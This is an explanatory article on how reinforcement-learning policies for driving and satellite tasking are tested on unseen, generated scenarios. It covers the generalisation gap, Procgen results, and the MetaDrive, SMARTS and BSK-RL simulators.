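# Testing Multi-Agent Driving and Satellite Policies on Generated Scenarios and Composable Missions

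## Why learned policies are tested on scenarios they have not seen

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts in a simulator, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the program observes into its next action. Researchers have trained policies to drive cars and to schedule the work of satellites. These policies often do well in the situations they trained on and much worse in others, so researchers also build simulators that vary the road, the traffic or the task to test whether the policies still work.

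For example, *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) trained policies to take a simulated car through intersections without traffic lights by repeatedly choosing whether to wait or go. The team trained a separate policy for each of five situations (a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes, a straight crossing, and a crossing of six lanes in heavy traffic). They then tested every policy in all five with no further training. The right-turn policy succeeded in 99.0% of right turns but 58.7% of six-lane crossings. The left-turn policy succeeded in 96.3% of the left turns it was trained on but 76.3% of left turns across two lanes.

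Roughly half of the right-turn policy's forty-point drop comes from the junction being harder, since even the policy trained on those six busy lanes managed only 78.5%. Some policies lost nothing when moved to a new situation. The left-turn policy, for example, handled 98.5% of right turns. But *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (Isele and Cosgun, 2017) describes a similar test on the same five situations, in which no policy trained elsewhere beat the one trained for the situation.

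### What the policy learns from

An agent is the car or satellite that a policy controls. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a time limit, and the success rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal. In the intersection experiments of Isele and colleagues, an episode lasted at most 20 seconds. The agent received a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. A five-second crossing without a collision therefore gave a total reward of about 0.75, and the penalty for one collision was more than a dozen times as large.

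Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward on the training road, including habits that work only there. For example, a car that enters an intersection as soon as the nearest lane clears may earn full reward on a narrow road but cause a crash on a wide one.

The policy also has to act on incomplete information, which researchers call partial observability. Isele and colleagues placed objects beside the road that hid approaching cars. With obstructions 90 metres long, a policy that could only wait or go succeeded in 26.3% of runs, while one that could also creep forward for a better view succeeded in 96.3%. Similarly, a satellite's policy might receive only its battery charge, the data in storage and the time until the next eclipse, which are a small part of the physical state that the simulator tracks.

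Other learners complicate matters further. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in one shared environment. Suppose cars A and B are merging. From A's side, B is part of the environment, and the chance that A's action a leads from situation s to situation s′ depends on what B does:

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here π_B(b | s) is the probability that B's policy picks action b, and the sum runs over all of B's actions. If B follows a fixed script, the left-hand side does not change and A can learn it. But if B is also learning, π_B changes with every update, and so does the environment A faces, even though the road and the laws of motion stay the same. Such an environment is called non-stationary. For example, A may learn to merge in front of B because B usually brakes. If B then learns that it need not brake, A's experience is out of date.

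*Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a trade-off between two ways of training. Training each agent on its own observations copes with large numbers of agents but often suffers from non-stationarity and poor coordination. Methods that let a shared evaluator see all the agents during training are more stable but need more computation as the group grows. A policy is fitted partly to the agents it trained with, which matters for testing because it may merge smoothly among them but badly among unfamiliar agents.

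### Measuring the generalisation gap

A scenario is one complete test case, made up of the map or orbits, the other actors, the tasks and the starting conditions. A distribution over scenarios defines which ones can occur and how often, such as two to four lanes, all equally likely, with light traffic twice as common as heavy. Researchers draw one set of scenarios for training and keep another, the held-out set, for testing only. Running the trained policy on held-out scenarios without more training is called zero-shot transfer.

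Write R(π, c) for the score of policy π in scenario c. The generalisation gap is then

gap(π) = average R(π, c) over training scenarios − average R(π, c) over held-out scenarios

A policy that succeeds in 95% of training scenarios and 60% of held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. Someone who had seen only the training figure would expect 50 failures in a thousand new scenarios, but the policy would fail in about 400.

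A small gap does not mean that a policy performs well, so the gap should be reported with both scores. A policy that scores 62% in training and 60% on held-out scenarios has a gap of only two points, but it is no better on new roads than the policy above. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still gives a reason to consider the gap itself. If algorithm A has a higher test score than algorithm B but also a much larger gap, an engineer may prefer B in a new setting because its performance there is less likely to differ from its training performance. This argument is strongest when the new setting also differs from the test set. When the held-out scenarios closely match the intended use, the held-out score is the better guide.

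How demanding a held-out test is depends on where its scenarios come from. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt et al., 2024), which models 16,334 real intersections in ten US cities, separates two protocols. A researcher can split one city's intersections into training and test sets, so that both come from the same distribution, or train in one city and test in another, where the mix of lane lengths, slopes and speed limits is different. The second protocol is more demanding, and a good result on the first does not show that a policy will do well on the second.

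### Four things a test can change

The most obvious difference between scenarios is the layout, which includes the shape of the road, the number of lanes or, for satellites, the orbits. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), researchers moved a racing policy to a new track with the same tyres. They had trained three versions of the policy, each with a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. One version beat the baseline's lap times after a single collision, but the other two left the track so often that the team stopped the runs.

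A test can instead keep the road and change how the other agents behave, such as by making drivers more aggressive or replacing the learned policies used in training with different ones. It can also change the task. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment, which determines what can happen, from the task, which sets the reward, the starting state and the end of the episode. The same road network can be used for any number of tasks, and a satellite can stay in the same orbit while its operators switch from scanning everything below to photographing a list of cities. Finally, a test can add noise, such as errors in sensor readings or actions that the vehicle carries out imprecisely.

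A policy that passes one of these tests may still fail another. Hu and colleagues point out that work on robustness usually covers resistance to noise and leaves out changes in the agents' relationships or goals, while work on transfer to new tasks tends to keep the same set of agents. In a 2018 video-game study by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training did improve its results on unseen levels. But the study also cites maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which similar randomness often failed to stop agents from memorising the mazes, so resistance to noise is poor evidence that a policy will handle new layouts.

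The number of things that change at once also matters. The six-lane crossing of Isele and colleagues had more lanes and denser traffic, with a 0.7 chance of a new car appearing each second, against 0.2 in the other four situations. We therefore cannot separate the effect of the lanes from that of the traffic in the 58.7% result.

Policies can succeed on layouts they have not seen. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021) describes an input format that leaves out the intersection's particular shape so that a policy can apply what it learned to other shapes. The format helped, but unevenly. Across seven test scenarios, one agent's success rate ranged from 58.0% to 99.2%, while another's stayed between 81.3% and 91.3%. *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Interaction-Aware Self-Driving at Unsignalized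 Intersections* (2025) reports successful zero-shot transfer to a single-lane intersection after training that moved from easy to difficult cases. This result is encouraging but covers only one junction on one map.

### Generating scenarios and recombining them

Testing on unseen scenarios requires a supply of them, and drawing each by hand is slow. Procedural generation uses an algorithm to build them from random numbers and rules. The program turns a scenario seed, a number such as 4172, into one particular level or road. The same seed always gives the same scenario, so a researcher can reserve seeds 1 to 1,000 for training and test on the rest. The generator can also produce bad scenarios. In one widely used set of generated games, the designers believed that more than 99% of levels were solvable but could not guarantee it.

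Scenarios are composable if their parts can be recombined to make new scenarios. Ten maps, ten traffic patterns and ten missions give a thousand combinations, and a tester can withhold two hundred of them from training while still training the policy on every map, traffic pattern and mission. *EOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scheduling Earth-observation satellites, makes its training cases this way, drawing satellites and tasks from a library and pairing them anew for each episode.

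A policy may still do poorly on a new combination of features, even if it saw each feature in training. Jayawardana and colleagues trained policies to reduce a fleet's emissions at traffic lights, withheld certain combinations of intersection features from training, and tested the policies only on those combinations. A model of ordinary human driving did better than both learning algorithms in almost all cases. The new combinations may not fully explain this result, since the same algorithms also did poorly in the cities where they had trained.

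### The evidence from video games

Much of this method comes from games. Until the late 2010s, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned to play or had memorized the levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game, CoinRun, to distinguish the two. A character starts at the left of a generated level and must reach a coin at the right without touching an obstacle. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, giving each agent the same amount of play, and then tested them on levels they had not seen. The team repeated the experiment five times with each of two neural networks.

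| Training levels | Smaller network: training / unseen (%) | Gap (points) | Larger network: training / unseen (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels had nearly perfect training scores but failed a third of new levels. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between training and test scores below two points, and the smaller one needed about 16,000. These figures don't carry over to other problems. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still had a gap of nearly 12 points.

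*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019; formally published in 2020) extended testing on procedurally generated levels to 16 games, the Procgen Benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on those they had trained on. Another experiment followed the older practice of training agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which they advanced when they finished a level and returned to the first when they failed. The agents became competent at the opening levels, but tests on randomly chosen sequences showed that they had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

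*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) found that training on generated levels could prevent overfitting to particular levels but leave agents overfitted to the generator. Such agents do well on the kind of level the generator produces and on little else. A held-out set from the same generator will not reveal this, because it contains the same kind of level.

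### Three simulators, three ways to vary a scenario

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a driving simulator that applies the Procgen idea to roads. The simulator joins road pieces such as curves, ramps and roundabouts into new maps, adds traffic, and divides the resulting scenarios into training and held-out sets. It can also load recorded maps and traffic.

SMARTS, developed by Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and university partners, focuses mainly on interaction between vehicles. The user supplies a map and writes a script that sets the routes, vehicles and traffic flows (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020, *SMARTS*). Each learning agent has a mission, which is to drive from a given start to a given goal. It shares the road with social vehicles, meaning every vehicle other than the one under test (the ego vehicle).

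*BSK-RL* (Stephenson and Schaub, 2024), from the University of Colorado Boulder, simulates satellites rather than cars. It connects a detailed spacecraft simulator to standard reinforcement-learning software and keeps the satellites, imaging requests, rewards and communication rules as separate parts. It handles both single satellites and constellations, which are groups of satellites that work on a shared set of tasks.

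MetaDrive generates roads, SMARTS composes scripted traffic and missions on supplied maps, and BSK-RL randomises and recombines satellites, requests and rewards. A held-out scenario in MetaDrive is therefore usually an unfamiliar road, whereas in SMARTS it may be a familiar road with new traffic or a new destination. In BSK-RL it could be a new list of requests for a satellite that starts with a half-empty battery. BSK-RL can randomise these conditions for every episode, so researchers who want to test a policy on unfamiliar conditions have to decide which orbits, requests or battery levels to keep out of training.

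## How MetaDrive and SMARTS build roads, traffic and driving missions

MetaDrive builds roads automatically, so it is the easier choice for researchers who want thousands of unfamiliar roads. SMARTS gives finer control over what happens on a single road.

### Building a road from blocks

MetaDrive's road generator, Block Incremental Generation (BIG), comes from its predecessor, PGDrive. In *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) divided roads into seven types of block that join end to end.

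| Block | Description |
|---|---|
| Straight | A plain stretch of road with adjustable length, lane width, number of lanes and lane markings |
| Curve | A bend with adjustable curvature, either circular or tightening gradually |
| Ramp | An entry or exit on the rightmost lane, with an extra lane for speeding up or slowing down |
| Fork | A place where lanes join or leave the main road |
| Roundabout | A circular junction with four exits and an adjustable radius |
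| T-intersection | A three-way junction with an adjustable turning radius |
| Intersection | A four-way junction with traffic in both directions |

Each block is a small graph whose edges are lanes and whose nodes are the points where lanes meet. It has spawn points, where vehicles can appear, and one or more sockets. A socket is a short, straight piece of road at the end of the lanes, to which another block can attach. A T-intersection has three sockets and a roundabout has four. Each block type also has a parameter space, the range from which the program draws a block's length, curvature, number of lanes and other properties. The 2020 paper names these parameters, but its text does not give the limits of their ranges.

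To build a map of n blocks, BIG works on one position at a time:

1. It picks one of the seven types, all equally likely, and draws values for its parameters.
2. It picks one socket on the new block and one on the road built so far.
3. It rotates the new block until the two sockets line up.
4. It checks whether any lane of the new block crosses a lane of the existing road. If so, it discards the block and returns to step 1. If not, it attaches the block and moves to the next position.
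5. After T failed tries at one position, it removes the previous block and draws a replacement for it.

Removing a block uses up one of the tries at that block's position, so repeated failures can undo the map all the way back to the first block. If the first position also runs out of tries, the program discards the map and starts another. It stops when it has made as many maps as the user asked for.

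For example, suppose T is 2 and the map needs three blocks. BIG first lays a 100-metre straight road running east, then attaches a tight curve that turns left through 135 degrees, so the road now heads north-west. For the third block, it draws a four-way intersection and joins it to the end of the curve. The intersection's left arm points south-west and cuts across the first straight, so BIG discards the intersection. Its second try, a roundabout, has an exit in the same direction and also collides.

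Both tries at the third position have now failed, so BIG removes the curve at the second position and counts it as one failed try there. It draws a ramp instead. The road now continues east, and the third position gets two new tries. The next block, a gentle curve, fits. The finished map is a straight, a ramp and a curve.

Seven block types give 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sequences of three blocks and 16,807 sequences of five, before counting variations in the blocks' parameters. Some sequences are less likely to become finished maps because their blocks collide more often. Junctions have more arms that can collide with other blocks, so maps with several junctions are probably rarer than the equal odds in step 1 suggest.

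The user can also fix the sequence of blocks and let only the parameters vary, to test a policy on many differently shaped versions of the same route. MetaDrive's *Environments*, a page of the simulator's current documentation, gives each block type a letter, so "SCrRX" means a straight, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and an intersection. The list of blocks has changed since the papers were published. It now has eleven usable codes, including a tollgate, a parking lot and separate blocks for merging and splitting lanes, and marks the original fork as work in progress.

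In the documentation's example, the policy is trained on seeds 1000 to 1999 and tested on seeds 0 to 199. Separate seeds matter even when the training and test maps differ in length. In the documentation's examples of three-block and five-block maps generated from the same seed, the shorter map forms part of the longer one or closely resembles it. A researcher who trained on three-block maps and tested on five-block maps with the same seeds might therefore be testing the policy partly on roads it was trained on.

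### MetaDrive's four managers

Li and colleagues build a MetaDrive scenario in layers, each handled by a separate component called a manager. Four basic managers run in order at the start of an episode. The map manager chooses a generated or imported map. The traffic manager then adds vehicles and gives them destinations, and the object manager scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down cars. Last, the agent manager sets up the vehicles under test, sends them observations and collects their actions.

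Everything these managers place on the map is an object with its own adjustable settings. A car's settings, for example, include its size, wheel friction and suspension stiffness. Each object also has a policy, which the user can change without changing the object. The same car can follow fixed rules in one scenario and a neural network in another. Even a tollgate has a policy, which is to hold each car for three seconds before letting it through.

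A researcher can create a new task on the same road by swapping one manager. Replacing the ordinary agent manager with the multi-agent version puts many learning vehicles on a map that previously had one. Adding the object manager to this setup creates a test of whether the group can avoid obstacles. The researcher can also keep a map from a real city and replace its recorded traffic with rule-driven cars.

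Scores from two such tasks may not be comparable, because the rules for ending an episode can change along with the manager. A crash ends the episode in the standard task, but in MetaDrive's safety task the simulator records a cost and the episode continues, so a policy could hit a cone and still reach its destination.

Some settings are also less informative than they look. In PGDrive, the traffic density D was the number of vehicles per lane for every 10 metres of road, so the number of vehicles was

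vehicles = D × L × X / 10

where L is the total length of road in metres and X is the average number of lanes. A three-lane map with 400 metres of road and a density of 0.1 would have 12 vehicles. But MetaDrive documentation now warns that the relationship between the setting and the number of vehicles is not obvious. On ten sample maps, a density of 0.1 gave an average of 8.0 vehicles and a density of 0.5 gave 43.4. The obstacle setting is further from proportional. On one map of five curves, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the number of obstacles from 12 to 27. Researchers should therefore report the number of vehicles and obstacles as well as the settings.

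### How MetaDrive's traffic moves

Most traffic on generated maps follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that traffic researchers have used since 2000. At each moment it sets a car's acceleration from the car's speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap is closing:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·τ + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable rate of braking, v₀ is the speed the driver wants, and δ is usually 4. The gap the driver wants, s\*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a time τ, and an allowance for approaching a slower car. On an empty road, the last term in the first formula disappears, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the real gap is smaller than s\*, the car brakes.

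This example of the formula uses values from a driving-model library by SISL, a Stanford laboratory; MetaDrive sets its own. The library's values include a desired speed of 29 m/s, a minimum gap of 5 metres, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². For a car travelling at 20 m/s behind another at the same speed, the desired gap is 5 + 20 × 1.5 = 35 metres. The car brakes at about 1.8 m/s² if the actual gap is 30 metres and accelerates at about 2 m/s² if it is 100 metres.

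The formula covers only speeding up and slowing down, so separate rules handle lane changes and emergency stops. To vary the traffic, the traffic manager randomises each vehicle's type, target speed, starting point and destination, and whether it drives aggressively or conservatively. Users can also have a trained policy that comes with the simulator control the traffic.

These rule-driven cars respond to the car under test, which makes the traffic more believable but can also hide mistakes. For example, a policy that cuts in too closely may avoid a crash only because the car behind brakes in time. The policy's success rate therefore depends partly on how well the other cars compensate for its errors.

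MetaDrive's traffic modes differ in when vehicles start moving. In respawn mode, vehicles drive from the beginning of the episode and reappear at a spawn point after reaching their destinations, which keeps the density steady. In trigger mode, vehicles stand still until the ego vehicle comes close. Cars in an intersection, for example, start moving only when the ego vehicle enters it. Li and colleagues designed this mode to produce as many interactions as possible, and it is now the default. Its drawback is that the ego vehicle keeps meeting cars that have only just pulled away. The current version adds a hybrid of the two modes and a basic mode with neither triggering nor respawning.

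On maps from real driving data, MetaDrive can replay the recorded vehicles exactly, but they cannot react to anything. In an example from the documentation, the ego vehicle stops where the original driver did not, and the replayed car behind keeps following its recording and hits it. Simply counting collisions would attribute this crash to the policy.

Alternatively, researchers can start the vehicles from their recorded positions and let IDM control them from then on. In the same scene, the car behind now stops in time. But after the first moment the traffic is no longer recorded human driving, so researchers have to choose between recorded human paths and vehicles that respond.

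### Writing a scenario in SMARTS

SMARTS users describe a scenario in a small scripting language embedded in Python. SMARTS's *Scenario Studio* lists seven kinds of input: a road map, traffic, social agents, ego agents, bubbles, friction patches and recorded traffic histories. Users first draw a map in the netedit editor or import one, then add the other parts in a script and run a command that builds the scenario.

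SMARTS defines traffic as flows, each of which sends a set number of vehicles per hour along one route. The route can be random or can start and finish at exact points on particular lanes. The documentation's basic example creates ten flows with random routes, each sending out 50 vehicles an hour. By default, the open-source traffic simulator SUMO moves these vehicles. SMARTS also has a simpler traffic engine of its own for maps in other formats.

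Each flow draws on one or more vehicle types, and the user can give a type a distribution of speeds instead of a single value. The basic example uses a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. SUMO multiplies the speed limit by a factor of this kind, so on a 50 km/h road the average driver in the example would drive at 40 km/h, and a driver one standard deviation faster would drive at 50 km/h.

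The minimum gap to the car ahead and a measure of imperfect driving can vary in the same way, but both have a default standard deviation of zero in the SMARTS reference. Unless the user changes these defaults, drivers of the same type differ in speed but share the same gap and degree of imperfection. Impatience, which affects how drivers wait at junctions, is a separate setting that SMARTS passes to SUMO.

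SMARTS's own traffic engine lets the user make drivers difficult in specific ways. According to the SMARTS reference, one setting controls the probability that a vehicle cuts in front of the agent for no reason, which is zero by default. Another setting makes drivers accept smaller gaps when they change lanes. It divides the gap a driver would normally require, so at a value of 2 a driver who wanted 20 metres accepts 10. A third setting controls whether vehicles at junctions yield to the agent always, never or only when the agent has right of way.

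These settings let a researcher change one condition at a time. For example, they could run a policy on the same map with the same flows and mission, first without arbitrary cut-ins and then with a 30% chance of one at each opportunity. Any consistent difference in the success rate would come from the cut-ins.

The user sets a mission's start and goal by road, lane and position, as for a route. The start can be a random point along the lane. The SMARTS reference also lists lap missions and endless missions. Friction patches make part of the road slippery for a set time. One example halves the grip over a large area for the first 20 seconds.

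SMARTS leaves the user to check that an agent's starting position is clear of other traffic. If the agent overlaps another vehicle at the start, the simulator immediately registers a collision and the episode ends before the policy has done anything. A researcher who does not remove these episodes will count them as failures of the policy.

Traffic can also run out. When a worker trains on a single scenario, the flows continue from one episode to the next. According to the documentation, each flow should therefore last at least as long as the whole training run. If a flow ends too early, later episodes take place on an increasingly empty road.

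### Bubbles and the Social Agent Zoo

Simple rules are enough for a car cruising along a motorway, but they imitate human drivers poorly at a busy merge. Zhou and colleagues wanted more sophisticated agents to drive the social vehicles in such places. Running one for every car in a city would take a great deal of computing power, most of it used on vehicles the ego vehicle never meets. They therefore created bubbles, regions of the map where these agents temporarily take over the passing traffic.

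SMARTS's *Bubbles* explains the handover. Outside the bubble, the ordinary traffic engine controls a car. As the car approaches, it enters a buffer zone called the airlock, where the new agent starts receiving observations but does not yet steer. The agent takes control when the car enters the bubble and hands it back to a traffic engine after the car has left both the bubble and the airlock. SMARTS also has to give the car a physical body and sensors for the handover, since the ordinary traffic engine treats vehicles as plain rectangles.

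A bubble can stay in one place, such as an unprotected left turn, or travel with a particular vehicle so that capable drivers always control the cars around it. The SMARTS reference also lists settings that limit how many cars a bubble can take over or switch it on only under certain conditions, and it sets the airlock's default width at 2 metres. A car at 50 km/h crosses that distance in about a seventh of a second, so an agent that needs several past observations to drive well would need a wider airlock.

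Bubbles complicate the replay of recorded traffic because, after an agent has controlled a recorded car, the car is usually no longer at its recorded position. Moving it back would make it jump, so SMARTS's own traffic engine drives it to its original destination instead.

The agents that take over inside bubbles come from the Social Agent Zoo, a shared library of driving policies. Zhou and colleagues intended the zoo to solve a circular problem. A policy needs realistic traffic to learn realistic driving, but realistic traffic requires policies that already drive realistically. They planned to build up the library over several generations. Researchers would train policies among the existing agents and add the good ones, so that the next generation would train in more varied traffic.

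Some of these agents would come from self-play, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Agents that learn only from each other may develop habits that no human driver has, so the plan also included agents based on real driving data or expert knowledge.

The public library is still small. SMARTS's *Agent Zoo* lists three agents, all entries to a 2022 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. SMARTS's *Source code for zoo.policies* contains several others, but many are basic tools that keep to a lane, follow a series of points or let a person drive with the keyboard. Researchers who want to test a policy among many kinds of skilled driver will have to train or write most of those drivers themselves.

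### What each simulator can vary

| Condition | MetaDrive | SMARTS |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout | BIG generates new maps, or the user imports real ones | The user draws or imports maps |
| Amount of traffic | One density setting for the map | An hourly rate for each flow |
| Other drivers | Mostly IDM with random target speeds, or a trained policy | Adjustable speed, gap, imperfection, cut-ins and yielding |
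| More capable drivers | The user assigns policies to individual vehicles | Bubbles assign agents to vehicles in chosen places |
| Hazards | Cones, barriers and broken-down cars | Slippery patches at set times and places |
| Agent's task | Reach a destination, with or without obstacles or other learners | Reach a goal, drive laps or drive without an end point |

MetaDrive and SMARTS differ most in how they build roads. The 2020 SMARTS paper describes no algorithm for generating them. Current versions of SMARTS let programmers supply their own function for creating a map, so they could write a generator themselves. Li and colleagues compared 18 driving simulators and credited only their own simulator, MetaDrive, with unlimited scenarios.

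This comparison is fair about roads, but it reflects what MetaDrive was built to do. SMARTS can also generate endless different episodes on a single map by combining random routes, speeds and starting positions. The comparison is also partly out of date, because it does not list SMARTS as importing real data, and SMARTS now accepts recorded traffic and maps in the format of the self-driving car company Waymo.

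MetaDrive can also draw on a wider range of data through a companion project, ScenarioNet, which converts recordings from several driving datasets into one format. Li and colleagues say that all of MetaDrive's features work with the converted scenarios. However, the MetaDrive documentation still lists support for SUMO and for OpenDRIVE, a common road map format, as work in progress, so moving a map from SMARTS to MetaDrive is not yet routine.

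Both simulators are still available, although the records of their maintenance are patchy. At the end of October 2026, Zhou and colleagues' package page for SMARTS listed version 2.0.1 as the latest release. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source projects, recorded a change to the SMARTS code on 29 July 2024. The group behind MetaDrive, metadriverse, listed an update to its simulator on 25 October 2024. People still install MetaDrive. In August 2026, pepy.tech's *metadrive-simulator* page showed 3,610 downloads in 30 days, though this total includes automated ones.

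Researchers who use either simulator should state the version as well as the seeds. MetaDrive's block types have changed since its first release, so seeds 0 to 199 may produce different roads in old and new versions.

### What the generators leave out

As with generated game levels, a held-out set of roads cannot test a policy outside the generator's ranges. For example, every road in the documentation's sample of 50 randomised MetaDrive maps had two or three lanes. A policy could succeed on all of them and still fail on a single-lane road or a six-lane crossing. A researcher would have to change the generator's lane range to test those cases.

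The documentation suggests a test of this kind for wheel friction, in which a policy trains on values from 1.0 to 1.4 and is tested on slipperier values from 0.6 to 1.0. If a range is too wide, some failures at its edge may come from conditions in which few drivers could stay on the road. MetaDrive's recommended friction range goes down to 0.1, and in a demonstration at that value a rule-driven car slid off a curve that it handled easily at 1.2.

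BIG also rules out some common road layouts. It never builds a bridge or an underpass, because it discards any block that crosses the existing road. The blocks also never form a loop, since each new one attaches at only one socket. Apart from the ring of a roundabout, there is only one route between any two parts of the map, so a policy tested on these maps never has to choose between two ways around a city block.

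The range of traffic behavior is also limited. ScenarioNet's *PG* page describes the vehicles in MetaDrive's generated scenarios as following hand-crafted rules, so they make only the mistakes those rules allow. SMARTS offers more ways to vary its drivers, but the user has to think of each variation and enable it.

MetaDrive's original paper also lists no pedestrians or cyclists among its road users. The current software recognises collisions with people and can end the episode after one, but the documentation still describes generated scenarios as roads with vehicles scattered on them. The standard held-out test is therefore a weak measure of how a policy behaves around pedestrians. The same group has put sidewalks and crosswalks into a separate simulator, MetaUrban, as the settings in its *rl environments* show. The SMARTS reference mentions pedestrians as a possible kind of traffic, but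 its default settings describe a car.

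## How BSK-RL assembles satellite missions

A satellite's orbit largely determines where it goes, so its policy mostly decides what to do along the way. BSK-RL therefore varies the satellite's starting condition, the tasks its operators want done, and the other satellites around it.

### The tasking problem

In Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration mission, one satellite earns reward for scanning the ground directly below it. Its policy repeatedly chooses one of four modes, each of which runs for a fixed time.

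| Mode | Duration | What the satellite does | When it gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 180 s | Points its instrument straight down and collects data | Its storage is full |
| Charge | 120 s | Turns its solar panels towards the sun | The Earth blocks the sun |
| Downlink | 60 s | Sends stored data to the ground, which frees space | None of the seven ground stations is in range |
| Desaturate | 60 s | Fires its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels | The wheels are already slow |

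Reaction wheels are motor-driven wheels inside the satellite. Speeding one up turns the satellite the opposite way, so the satellite can aim its instrument without using fuel. But small outside forces also push on the satellite, and the wheels have to spin faster to counter them. Faster wheels use more power, and a wheel at its top speed (6,000 rpm in this mission) can't speed up any further to counter those forces.

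The instrument records half a megabyte per second and the satellite can store 5,000 megabytes, so empty storage fills after 10,000 seconds of scanning, which is less than two orbits. The transmitter can empty the storage in 100 seconds, but only within range of a ground station. The battery holds 200 watt-hours, and the instrument and basic systems together use 40 watts. A satellite at 30% charge could therefore scan for at most 90 minutes without sunlight, and for less time because the wheels also use power.

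An episode lasts five orbits, or about eight hours. Scanning without a break would earn a total reward of 1, and a failure such as an empty battery subtracts 1. Because one failure cancels the best possible score, a policy that scans whenever it can will do badly.

### From physics to reward

The lowest layer of BSK-RL is Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator that calculates how a satellite moves, turns, charges and stores data. Its world model covers gravity, the atmosphere and the position of the sun. Each satellite has a dynamics model for its physical parts and a flight software model for the programs that control them.

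The policy can affect the simulation only through the flight software, as on a real satellite. When the policy chooses "charge", the flight software starts turning the satellite towards the sun, and the physics determines how much power the panels collect, so the battery doesn't gain a fixed amount such as 10%. Stephenson and Schaub argue that this detail matters because planners built on simplified models are often too cautious or produce plans that the satellite cannot carry out.

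In the next layer, each satellite has an observation list and an action list. The observation list sets what the policy receives, which in the demonstration is the storage level, battery charge, wheel speeds, two pointing errors, the times of the next eclipse and ground-station pass, and the time elapsed. The action list sets what the policy can choose and converts each choice into flight software settings.

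The mission has three more parts. The scenario defines what the satellites should observe, such as a list of imaging requests and their priorities. The data manager checks the simulation for progress on those requests, and the rewarder turns this progress into a score. In a constellation, a communication rule also determines which satellites share their records.

Suppose a policy chooses to photograph the third target ahead. The flight software turns the satellite, and the instrument takes the picture once the target is in range and the satellite is steady. The data manager detects new data for that request and records it as complete. The rewarder then gives a reward equal to the request's priority if no satellite had already photographed the target. Finally, the communication rule determines which other satellites get this information.

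The rewarder has access to more information than any satellite. *Data & Reward*, from the AVS Lab (the Boulder group that develops BSK-RL), explains that the rewarder can withhold the reward for a repeated picture even if the satellite had no access to information about the first. The same action can therefore earn full reward or nothing in situations that look the same to the satellite.

BSK-RL also checks for failures at every step, usually an empty battery, a saturated wheel or too low an orbit. A failure ends the episode in a single-satellite mission, but in a constellation BSK-RL removes only the failed satellite and the rest continue. A good total score can therefore hide the loss of one or two satellites, so researchers should also report how many survived.

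### What changes at each reset

At the start of every episode, BSK-RL discards the old Basilisk simulation and builds a new one. The user can give any setting either a fixed value or a function that draws a new value each time. Stephenson and Schaub publish these ranges for their scanning satellite:

| Starting condition | How BSK-RL draws it |
|---|---|
| Battery charge | Evenly from 30% to 100% |
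| Data in storage | Evenly from 0% to 80% of capacity |
| Speed of each of three wheels | Evenly from −3,000 to 3,000 rpm |
| Outside torque on each axis | From a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0001 newton-metres |

They recommend randomising the orbit and the date too, so that the policy doesn't learn a routine that suits only one pattern of sunlight and ground stations. In missions with imaging requests, BSK-RL also draws a new list of requests. The AVS Lab's *API Reference* says users can also randomise the world model's settings and the length of the episode.

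Because these values are drawn separately, a satellite may start with little power just as it enters the Earth's shadow. Stephenson and Schaub note that some starts leave it no way to survive. As with MetaDrive's most slippery roads, some failures therefore can't be used to judge the policy. Running several different policies from the same start, including one that only charges, could help identify these failures.

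After the reset, nothing in the simulator's physics is random. If the satellite is in state s and takes action a, the simulator always produces the same next state s′:

P(s′ | s, a) = 1

Even the external torque stays at the value drawn for that episode, so the variety comes from the starting draws and the scenario. A deterministic policy gives the same result every time it runs from the same scenario seed, so a researcher needs a new draw for each different test.

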